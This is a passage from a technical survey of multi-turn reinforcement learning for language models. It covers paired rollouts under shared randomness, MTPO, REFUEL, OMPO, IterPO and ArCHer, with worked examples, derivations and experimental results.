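The luck share, $\lambda$, is the fraction of the variance that the schedule explains. In the safe/risky example, suppose the gamble's outcome is fixed in advance. A model that takes the risk half the time averages 3.5 if the gamble will succeed and 1 if it won't, so $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}} = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2.5^2 = 1$. The remaining variance is 1.25, so the luck share is $1/2.25 \approx 0.44$.

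Besides skill, the remainder includes the model's random sampling and any interaction between its choices and the schedule, for instance when a tool fails and only some runs retry the call.

### Giving sibling runs the same luck

A trainer who controls the simulator can give every run in a group the same schedule and draw a new one for the next group. Each run still faces the same odds as before. Sakib calls these paired rollouts. Two runs may make different calls in a different order, so the trainer matches random draws by event rather than by position. An event is identified by the tool, the resource (such as one order) and the number of times the run has already made that request. If two runs each request order 17 for the first time with the same tool, either both meet the same fault or neither meets one.

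Pairing removes the schedule's contribution from comparisons within a group:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i - R_j) = \begin{cases} 2(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}) & \text{with independent schedules}, \\ 2\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}} & \text{with a shared schedule}. \end{cases}$$

In the safe/risky example, pairing lowers the variance from 4.5 to 2.5, but with two runs per group it doesn't change the variance of the gradient, so the drop is no reason to expect faster learning. Pairing only makes two runs that both took the risk get the same result, and such a pair teaches the model nothing about whether to take it.

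With eight runs per group, pairing the runs on a shared schedule makes the gradient estimate worse. Its variance, measured on the log-odds of the risky action, rises from 0.056 to 0.200. About four of the runs take the risk, and on a shared schedule they all win or all lose, so the group contains only one draw of the gamble. With independent schedules, each of those runs is a separate draw, and their average estimates the gamble's value reasonably well. Pairing helps when luck obscures a comparison between choices, but here the model needs to learn the odds of the gamble itself.

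Sakib gives a similar counterexample with an unreliable grader. The model is equally likely to choose a right or a wrong answer, and the grader marks a right answer wrong 10% of the time. If the grader's mistakes affect either every right answer in a group of eight or none, instead of occurring independently, the variance of reward differences falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

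For this kind of grading noise, Sakib proves exactly when pairing lowers the variance of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\mathrm{clean}}\|^2 < \frac{1}{G^2}\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\, \|S_i - \bar S\|^2.$$

On the left, $g_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the group's gradient without grading mistakes. On the right, $r_i$ is 1 for a truly successful run and 0 otherwise, so the sum measures how widely the directions $S_i$ of successful runs spread around the group's average. In the two-answer example, all the right answers push the single parameter the same way, and the condition fails. Long runs by a language model differ in many tokens, so their directions spread much more.

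The benefit is clearest in groups where every run truly succeeded, because they contain no useful contrast and the correct update is zero. If the grader makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, 57% of such groups of eight receive unequal grades. When it wrongly fails one run of the eight, standardisation gives that run an advantage of −2.47 and the others +0.35, so the model learns to avoid a correct solution. If the mistake is shared, every run gets the same grade and the update is zero.

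If the trainer only subtracts the mean reward, pairing doesn't change the average update for any group. Dividing by the standard deviation as well removes this guarantee, because the standard deviation depends on all the group's rewards, and pairing changes how those rewards vary together.

### Pairing in a simulated back office

To test whether pairing helps in practice, Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. The model could search for customers, change addresses, issue refunds and ship orders. A request counted as solved only if every field in the final database matched the correct one. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error, a rate limit or an outdated record. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct runs as failures.

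Each design had three training runs of 100 steps, with eight attempts per prompt. Sakib set the criteria for success in advance, although one of the paired runs had already finished. Pairing had to raise average success over training by at least 0.03 and produce a gain in each of the three matched comparisons.

| Measure | Independent | Paired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average over training | 0.592 | 0.629 | +0.037 |
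| Tool faults, final success | 61.8% | 66.8% | +5.1 points |
| Grading mistakes, average over training | 0.862 | 0.864 | +0.003 |
| Grading mistakes, final success | 88.0% | 89.4% | +1.4 points |

Neither condition met the criterion. With tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one of the three comparisons was −0.002, and the 95% interval ran from −0.004 to +0.078. The final gains under faults were all positive, at 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, which is encouraging but weak evidence. When Sakib repeated one of the paired grading runs on different hardware, its average over training changed by 0.05, more than either difference between the designs.

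With tool faults, the luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 before training to between 0.44 and 0.53 after it, so chance explained more of the variance in the end. These values partly reflect the simulator's design. An earlier version had a luck share of only 0.03, and Sakib revised the environment before the main experiment. A developer would have to measure the luck share in the actual training environment before expecting similar effects.

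Sakib also measured gradients directly at eight saved versions of the model. When only the mean was subtracted, pairing lowered the gradients' variance at all eight, by 21 to 30% for grading mistakes and by 40 to 63% for tool faults. With standardised weighting, which is closer to what training used, pairing lowered the variance in 15 of 16 measurements. But most of these versions came from the run that learned no faster than its independent counterpart, so less noisy gradients evidently didn't guarantee faster learning.

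One possible reason is that pairing also removes some useful comparisons. With tool faults, 52 to 54% of paired groups produced no update because their rewards were identical, compared with about 13% of independent groups. Some of the lost differences came only from luck, but others may have come from better choices that avoided trouble. Each batch also contains only one schedule per prompt instead of eight, so the model trains on fewer combinations of faults.

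Pairing runs requires control over the source of the randomness. A trainer can make a simulated tool fail the same way in every run, but can't hold the random variation in a live customer's reactions fixed across eight conversations. With a simulated customer, runs of the same task already share the hidden goal if the task fixes it. The customer's sampled wording is harder to match, because the customer may be answering a different question in each run.

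## Multi-turn RLHF with values for whole turns

A trainer can average over customers' replies even if two customers can't be made to reply alike. Two methods from 2024 use this average in RLHF for conversations. They value a whole turn by what happens after it on average. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which learns from preferences between finished conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposed REFUEL, which compares two continuations of one conversation.

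### How MTPO values a turn

Shani and colleagues want the judge to see how a conversation ends. A judge who sees only that turn may rate a clarifying question below a direct answer, because the question's benefit depends on the user's reply and on how the model uses it. A car seller's high opening price can look like a mistake for the same reason.

Their judge therefore compares the final histories of two runs from the same prompt. Its verdicts don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each run a utility, so that a judge who usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. The combined preferences of many people can violate this rule, and then no utility describes them. MTPO instead looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, after accounting for the KL penalties. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game the language model plays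 against itself, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Write $\Pr(\tau \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a run $\tau$ beats a fresh run by policy $\pi'$, and $\Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the average of this over the runs of $\pi$. The first player tries to maximise the following payoff, and the second tries to minimise it:

$$\Pr(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi'} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

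When the current policy plays against itself, the value of a turn is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\Pr(\tau \succ \pi) - \beta \sum_{k > h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\big) \;\Big|\; s_h, a_h\Big].$$

The paper's definition also subtracts the penalty at turn $h$, which is the same for every option the model has at that turn. The expectation over $P$ covers the reply to this turn and all later replies. The win probability also averages over the replies in the opponent's run.

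In the parcel dialogue, suppose the model currently splits evenly between asking about the neighbour and sending a replacement. Asking wins 75% of comparisons with the model's own runs if the neighbour has the parcel and 35% if she doesn't. Sending a replacement wins 55%. Leaving aside later penalties, asking is worth $\tfrac14 \times 0.75 + \tfrac34 \times 0.35 = 0.45$. If these win rates stay fixed and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy asks 27% of the time. With the tilted backup, asking would be valued at 0.62 and the policy would ask 66% of the time. MTPO avoids this optimism because it averages over replies before it applies an exponential.

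However, MTPO averages win probabilities, which can rank actions differently from average utilities. In the earlier 10/−1 example, the risky action wins only 41.5% of its comparisons with the safe one, so MTPO would also favour the safe action, even though its average utility is lower. That choice is correct under MTPO's objective, but the objective is wrong for a developer who cares about average utility.

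The opponent's run also starts from the original prompt, not from the current history. After bad luck, the model can therefore be so far behind that a risky finish is more likely to win than a safe one with a better average value. Suppose the opponent's runs are worth 0 to a Bradley-Terry judge. A safe finish worth −3 wins about 5% of the time. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and −8 averages −4 but wins about 25% of the time, so MTPO trains the model to take the gamble.

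Shani and colleagues also derive a multi-turn version of RLHF, which replaces the win probability with the score of a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the judge's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the reward model can give a lucky run a high score and an unlucky run a low one, and training averages the scores. This version would choose correctly in both examples. DPO can't do the same because its log-ratio reward can't depend on the reply.

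### One divergence becomes a sum over turns

The payoff penalises the divergence between whole conversations, but a trainer can only change the model's choices at individual turns. A short lemma connects the two. For any two policies in the same environment, the reply probabilities cancel, as they did in the divergence from the reference policy, and only the log-ratios of the model's turns remain. At each history, the average log-ratio over the turns that $\pi$ might write is the KL divergence between the two policies there. This gives

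$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\pi'}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right].$$

The optimal policy for the parcel dialogue (with the original utilities and $\beta = 1$) illustrates the lemma. Its first turn diverges from the reference policy by 0.013. Its second turn diverges by 0.328 if the neighbour has the parcel and by 0.111 if she doesn't, or 0.165 on average. Only 58% of runs reach the second turn, so the whole conversation diverges by $0.013 + 0.58 \times 0.165 \approx 0.109$. The replies themselves are not penalized, but they determine how often each history occurs and so how much its divergence counts.

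The cancellation requires $P$ to be the same for both policies. If a developer changes the simulated user between the reference runs and the new ones, the divergence between conversations also includes the difference between the two simulated users.

### The self-play update and its guarantee

In each round, MTPO changes the policy at every history according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta \eta_t}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1 - \beta \eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t}(s, a)},$$

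where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The first factor pulls the model towards the reference policy, the second keeps it near its current behaviour, and the third favours turns that tend to win. If the policy stops changing, then $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi^*$, and solving for it gives $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{Q^{\pi^*}/\beta}$. This has the same form as the optimal policy for an ordinary utility.

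To prove convergence, Shani and colleagues first bound how far each update leaves the policy from the equilibrium at a single history. They then average these bounds over the histories that the equilibrium policy visits. The lemma combines the divergences into one divergence between conversations, and the remaining terms add up to the current policy's payoff against itself minus the equilibrium policy's payoff against it. This difference can't be positive, because no policy does better than even against the equilibrium. What remains is

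$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi^*} \| p_{\pi_{t+1}}) \le (1 - \beta \eta_t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi^*} \| p_{\pi_t}) + 2 \eta_t^2 B^2,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the Q-values. Each round shrinks the distance and adds a smaller error. With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi^*} \,\|\, p_{\pi_t}) \le \frac{32\, H B^2}{\beta^2 (t+1)}, \qquad B \le \max\Big\{4 \beta H \log \tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}},\, 1\Big\}.$$

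Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any turn. The theorem allows random replies, but it assumes a fixed environment, a judge whose verdict doesn't depend on the order of the two runs, exact Q-values, and a separate update for every history and turn.

No language model meets the last two conditions, and the bound is far too loose to predict training time. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.1$ and a probability of $e^{-100}$ for the rarest turn, it guarantees a divergence below 1 only after about five billion rounds. Longer messages can easily have even lower probabilities. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the update moves the policy toward the right target.

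The version for neural networks samples two conversations per prompt and uses a trained preference model to pick the better one. It then estimates how much each turn helped, using a value network that predicts one number per turn rather than one per token. It drops the term that keeps each update near the current policy and relies on the reference penalty for stability. Each sampled conversation still contains only one reply at each point, so the averaging over possible replies happens across many training conversations.

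A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies for self-play. Shani and colleagues suspect that the mixture helps by producing more varied runs, since the model learns little from two nearly identical conversations.

### A simulated classroom and a simulated car dealer

For their main experiment, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The student may prefer discussions, lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher isn't told which. The student's replies are therefore random from the teacher's side, like those of a customer with a hidden goal.

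Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the initial conversations. The researchers trained one T5 model on them to play the teacher and another to play the student. T5 is an older family of language models. The researchers used versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then sampled pairs of new conversations, had Gemini Ultra choose the better one in each pair, and trained the reward and preference models on those choices.

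Gemini Ultra also judged the final test. The table shows how often it preferred MTPO-τ's conversations, over 1,000 comparisons per entry.

| Model size | Against imitation only | Against single-turn RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 91.4% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 95.9% | 95.1% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% may be a misprint, because the paper also reports that single-turn RLHF wins the reverse comparison 6.9% of the time, which implies 93.1% for MTPO-τ. The lead is large either way. The margins were smaller in a wider comparison with a different judge, Flan-T5 XL, where MTPO-τ won 58.8% of the time against multi-turn RLHF and 64.6% against single-turn RLHF.

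One single-turn baseline took later turns into account by continuing both candidate messages to the end of the conversation before collecting a preference label. Multi-turn RLHF still beat the RLHF version of this baseline 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues point out that such labels reflect how the old policy would continue the conversation, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

The second experiment used Car Dealer, an existing environment in which a T5 dealer tries to sell a car to a T5 customer for the highest possible price. A Flan-T5 model extracts the price from the conversation. The reward is numerical, so MTPO can be compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

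| Method | Source of feedback | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Actual prices | 58.4 |
| MTPO | Preferences computed from actual prices | 57.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | Reward model trained on preferences | 53.2 |
| MTPO | Preference model trained on preferences | 58.6 |

The 95% intervals over five seeds are ±0.2 or ±0.3. Multi-turn RLHF should have the advantage here, because the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the goal is a high average price. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model generalises better than a reward model. That could explain the last two rows, but it doesn't explain why MTPO did better with a learned imitation of the feedback than with the real feedback. A difference of a point or two may therefore come from details of the training.

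### What the judge and the simulated student leave open

Gemini Ultra both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the high win rates show that MTPO-τ learned to produce conversations that Gemini rates highly. Shani and colleagues accept this and describe agreement with Gemini as the experiment's true goal. Human teachers or students might prefer other conversations.

The test also doesn't measure learning, since a real student could enjoy the lesson and remember nothing. The judge has instructions to consider things other than whether the student understood the topic, such as clarity, enthusiasm and participation.

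The student is a small model trained on Gemini's writing, and the teacher is both trained and tested with this kind of student, so it may learn which phrases reliably make that model sound engaged. Testing with a new simulated student would be a partial check, but that student could share many of the same tendencies.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of averaging over replies. MTPO differs from the single-turn baselines both in its labels and in how it values each turn, which is by the whole conversation. A sharper test would vary the randomness of the student's replies and measure whether MTPO's lead grows with it.

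### REFUEL compares two futures

MTPO needs a value network, which takes a lot of memory when it is as large as the policy. REFUEL avoids the value network by computing values from the policy's probabilities, as DPO does, but it compares turns that share a history.

Each training example takes four steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ talks to the user up to a randomly chosen turn, which gives a history $s$.
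2. The policy writes two alternative turns, $a$ and $a'$.
3. It continues each conversation separately to the end, with new user replies.
4. A reward model scores the finished conversations, $u(\tau)$ and $u(\tau')$.

Let $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ be the average final reward if the model writes $a$ and the current policy does the rest. The best next policy, with a penalty for leaving the current one, satisfies

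$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = Q^{\pi_t}(s, a) - \beta \log Z(s).$$

Both alternatives share $s$, so $Z(s)$ cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. The difference in their log-ratio rewards should equal the difference in their Q-values. REFUEL doesn't know the Q-values, but the difference in final rewards equals the difference in Q-values on average. Its loss is therefore

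$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s)} - \big[u(\tau) - u(\tau')\big]\right)^2.$$

The final reward still includes random variation from the later replies. REFUEL relies on the form of its loss to average this variation out, rather than estimating or subtracting it.

### Why squared error finds the average

Write $G$ for the difference in log-ratio rewards and $D$ for the random difference in final rewards. For a given history and pair of turns, the average squared error is

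$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G - D)^2\big] = \big(G - \mathbb{E}[D]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(D).$$

The variance from random replies makes the loss larger, but it doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss is still smallest when $G$ equals the average reward difference.

DPO would turn each reward difference into a verdict. With a Bradley-Terry judge, its logistic loss fits the win rate, $\sigma(G) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(D)]$, as in the 10/−1 example. The two solutions are

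$$G_{\text{squared}} = \mathbb{E}[D], \qquad G_{\text{logistic}} = \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(D)]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(D)]}.$$

They agree if $D$ is constant, which is why the choice matters less when nothing random follows the turn.

Suppose a support agent can offer a voucher, for a guaranteed reward of 1, or refer the case to a manager. The manager approves a full refund one time in four, for a reward of 6, and otherwise the reward is 0. Referring the case has an expected reward of 1.5, so it is the better choice. The reward for referring minus the reward for the voucher is 5 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the current policy choose each action with probability 1/2.

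| Loss and data | Fitted difference | Probability of referring the case |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on rewards | 0.50 | 62% |
| Logistic loss, Bradley-Terry verdicts | −0.20 | 45% |
| Logistic loss, higher reward always wins | −1.10 | 25% |

The last row discards the most information, because it records only that the referral loses three times in four. Gao and colleagues label the pairs for their DPO baselines this way, choosing the conversation with the higher reward.

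The drawback of squared error is that its targets are noisy. In the example, the reward difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 around an average of 0.5, so even 100 pairs from the same history would leave a standard error of 0.26. REFUEL normally collects one pair per history and relies on the network to generalise across similar histories. It also needs a numerical reward with a meaningful scale. If the reward model rated a refund at 3 instead of 6, the average would favour the voucher.

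Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for REFUEL that holds when replies are random. It assumes that each regression predicts differences in Q-values well, on average, for the conversations that the current policy produces. The guarantee covers comparisons only with policies whose histories and turns the current policy has a reasonable chance of producing. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the trained policies falls short of such a policy by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus a term for the regression error. The proof starts from a uniformly random policy, whereas the experiment with a simulated user starts from a finished chat model and runs for two rounds, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the experiment's results.

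### REFUEL, DPO and REBEL with a simulated user

In that experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and the trained model was Llama-3-8B. Conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, and lasted up to five turns in training. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

The baselines included DPO and REBEL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that applies the squared-error loss to single answers. The table shows win rates in percent after each turn. "Recorded" histories come from a dataset, and "fresh" ones from the current policy.

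| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, fresh histories | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, any turn, recorded histories | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, fresh histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, recorded histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
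| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL trails several baselines at the first turn but leads them from the third turn on. It also scores higher than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at turns 4 and 5. With 500 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so some of these leads, including the one over REBEL at turn 5, are weak evidence that REFUEL is better.

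Gao and colleagues mainly credit fresh conversation histories and long-term rewards. A model trained on recorded conversations doesn't practice continuing its own dialogue, which it has to do in use. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about newer agents, attributing their gains mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors rather than to consistently better single actions. It also finds that the advantage can shrink or reverse when the agent has few interactions available.

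The experiment only weakly tests squared error against logistic loss, since no DPO baseline uses fresh histories at every turn as REFUEL does. The closest comparison is between REBEL and DPO when both train on any turn from recorded histories, where REBEL leads by 1.5 points on average. When both train only on the last turn, no random reply follows, and the theory predicts a smaller difference. REBEL's lead there is 1.0, −0.1 or 0.6 points, depending on the data. The pattern is in the predicted direction but well within the noise.

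A second experiment replaced the simulated user with questions from existing datasets, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. Chance differences in the user's replies therefore couldn't favor one alternative over the other. REFUEL still led the fresh-history version of REBEL, by 82.8% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and by 79.6% to 73.4% on UltraInteract. Much of its practical advantage therefore seems to come from training on its own conversations. Some of the questions came from real people, but those people weren't reacting to the trained model.

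### A verdict after every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, also use a game, but one that is judged after every turn. Two copies of the model start from the same prompt and hold separate conversations. At each turn, a judge compares the two conversations so far, and each copy tries to win as many comparisons as possible. This is a Markov game, which extends a decision process to several players.

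The value of a turn now depends on where both players are. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues define it as

$$Q(s, a, s', a') = r(s, a, s', a') + \mathbb{E}_{o,\, o'}\big[V\big((s, a, o),\, (s', a', o')\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first conversation so far, and $o$ and $o'$ are the replies that the two players receive. The ordinary average over both replies makes this a causal backup.

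Their main algorithm is Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO). "Optimistic" refers to the way each update guesses the next payoff, as twice the latest payoff minus the previous one. To come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, OMPO needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, while the guarantee for the simpler version, MPO, is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. In ten small artificial environments where Wu and colleagues could compute everything exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

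Like DMPO, OMPO works with occupancy measures, but it adds the constraint that DMPO's formula lacks. The visits to each history must match what the earlier turns and the environment's true reply probabilities would produce. OMPO therefore can't make a lucky reply more common or give first turns only 5% of the visits in a two-turn dialogue.

In the practical algorithm, Wu and colleagues save computation by replacing the Q-value with the judge's preference between two answers at the current turn, which removes the average over future replies. Comparing entire continuations instead gave only a slight improvement in the first two rounds and a similar win rate by the third. This could mean the test rewards good individual answers more than planning.

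In the OMPO experiments, Mistral-7B was trained on multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4o mini rated every round of dialogue from 1 to 10. OMPO raised the average rating from 6.22 to 6.78, compared with 6.58 for the best competing method. DPO reached 6.36 after one round of training and fell to 5.39 after three.

Shani and colleagues would object to verdicts after every turn, because a clarifying question may lose its own comparison before its benefit appears. Wu and colleagues reply that such verdicts show more precisely which steps were good. Under their full objective, a useful question can still make up for that loss through later comparisons if the conversation lasts long enough. The one-turn shortcut favors such a question only if the judge already takes the later benefit into account.

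### From simulated users to deployed systems

Some of these procedures are harder with real customers. Gao and colleagues call returning to an earlier history trivial, which is true for a simulated user because the software can feed the same text back to the model. A person can't forget the first version of a message and react afresh to the second, so REFUEL's paired continuations don't carry over directly. MTPO could compare conversations with two customers who open with the same complaint, but the customers might have different problems, and training would need many such comparisons to average out the difference.

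*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) presents IterPO, a method designed for this situation. A company releases a model to some of its users, records complete conversations and their outcomes for days or weeks, retrains the model offline, and releases it again. The method doesn't require replaying conversations or use simulated users in training.

Each retraining has two stages. First, a network learns from recorded conversations to predict the eventual reward, given a history and the model's next turn. With squared error, its ideal prediction is the average reward over everything that might have followed. The trainer then samples several possible turns at each recorded history and applies single-turn GRPO, using the network's prediction as the reward. If the predictions are exact and the new policy chooses turns with at least as high a predicted value as the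 old policy's at every history, it does at least as well as the old policy over the whole conversation.

This arrangement also removes one cause of the problem with dividing by a group's standard deviation. The rewards in a group are now estimated averages instead of single outcomes, so a lucky reply to one candidate no longer changes the spread, although errors in the network's estimates still can.

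Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B played both the trained agent and its fixed counterpart. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. The scores below are average rewards on new scenarios, discounted by 10% per turn. "One-turn GRPO" ignores later turns. MT-KTO is a multi-turn version of KTO that labels each conversation by whether it ended in agreement.

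| Task | Before training | MT-KTO | One-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling goods (Craigslist) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money (Ultimatum) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items (Deal or No Deal) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies (CaSiNo) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

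IterPO scores highest on five tasks, with its largest leads where the agents bargain over several things at once. On Craigslist, ignoring future turns barely lowers the score. Part of the improvement comes from shorter conversations, which the discount rewards, but the final deals also improved on all six tasks. IterPO also beat ArCHer, a method that trains a turn-level critic off-policy, on every task except CaSiNo.

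Jiang and colleagues warn that average outcomes could be harder to predict in very long or very random conversations. A human negotiator would probably be less predictable than another copy of Qwen, so we can't tell from these results how much data real users would require. In a staged release, a company could at least check the new model directly by randomly assigning customers to it or the old one. The difference in average outcomes would reflect customers' actual replies, even if the value network was inaccurate.

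## Hierarchical actor-critic training for agents

IterPO's value network learns from a conversation only after it has ended. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), the older method that IterPO beat on five of six negotiation tasks, can learn from a single turn, even one that an earlier version of the model wrote. It divides the training between two levels. A turn-level critic estimates how well the task will go, on average, after a complete message or tool call. A token-level actor, the language model itself, learns to write turns that the critic rates highly.

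MTPO also estimates the value of whole turns, but it samples new conversations for every update. ArCHer stores and reuses all its past interactions, which saves a lot of time when each new one requires a web server or a person.

### The losses for the critic and the actor

The critic has two parts, $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $V_\psi(s)$. They estimate average discounted reward under the current policy, with no KL penalty, so they are ordinary values and not soft ones. Each stored turn consists of a history $s$, the turn $a$, its reward $r$ and the next history $s'$. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the store and $w_1, \dots, w_L$ for the tokens of a turn, the losses are

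$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\big(V_\psi(s) - Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[A(s,a) \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\phi(w_i \mid s, w_{1:i-1})\Big], \qquad A = Q_\theta - V_\psi.$$

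The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the targets steady. The first loss fits the value of a turn to its reward plus the value of the history that followed. The second fits the value of a history to the average value of the turns the current policy would write next. The third raises the probability of turns with a positive advantage $A$ and lowers it for turns with a negative one.

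One of the paper's sample runs comes from WebShop. The instruction asks for a "citrus yao" conditioner made with natural ingredients for under $50. The agent searches, opens a product, selects the "citrus yao" style and buys. With the paper's discount of 0.9 for this task and some invented critic values, the turn "click[citrus yao]" goes through training as follows:

1. The shop confirms the selection and gives no reward yet. The trainer stores the turn.
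2. Suppose the critic values the next history at 0.70. The target for $Q$ is then $0 + 0.9 \times 0.70 = 0.63$.
3. At the same stored history, the actor writes new turns. Half the time it selects the style again, worth 0.63, and half the time it buys immediately, worth 0.45. $V$ moves towards the average, 0.54.
4. Selecting the style has an advantage of +0.09, and buying immediately has one of −0.09. Every token in a turn gets that turn's advantage as its weight.

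For the purchase that follows, the target is just the final score, which was 0.75 in this run. (The agent never selected the size option labelled "conditioner", which may be why it lost a quarter of the score.)

Giving every token the same weight is noisy when turns are long. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that subtracts a token-level baseline, which predicts the advantage from the part of the turn written so far. This version does much better on a task with long, varied questions.

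### Where the randomness enters

Steps 3 and 4 don't involve the shop. While the actor writes a turn, each token leads to one known next state, as in ordinary text generation. Randomness enters only between turns, when the shop or the user responds, and the first loss handles it.

Suppose a live shop shows the right product on the first page for 80% of identical searches. The next history has a value of 0.70 if the product appears there and 0.20 if it doesn't, so with a discount of 0.9, the stored searches have targets of 0.63 and 0.18. As in REFUEL, squared error is smallest at the average target, which here is $0.8 \times 0.63 + 0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.54$. The first loss therefore gives the discounted causal backup.

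Once the critic has averaged over the replies, writing a turn is a single-turn problem with $Q$ as the utility, so single-turn methods remain valid. With a KL penalty, DPO would also work on pairs of candidate turns that share a history, provided that the preference labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with the critic's values as utilities. ArCHer uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that a turn-level critic is easier to learn than a token-level one because it passes value back over fewer steps. Their theorem bounds the error in the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, which is 7.6 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and turns of $L = 64$ tokens. This compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that a token-level critic does worse on any particular task. In practice, one token-level method took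 more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while imitating the best runs took less than a day.

### What the critic has to get right

The argument depends on the critic being accurate, because the actor is trained on the critic's estimates and not directly on outcomes. If the critic overrates some kind of text, the actor learns to write it. Zhou and colleagues train the critic alone for the first 10 to 20 iterations, then update it 50 times for every 3 actor updates.

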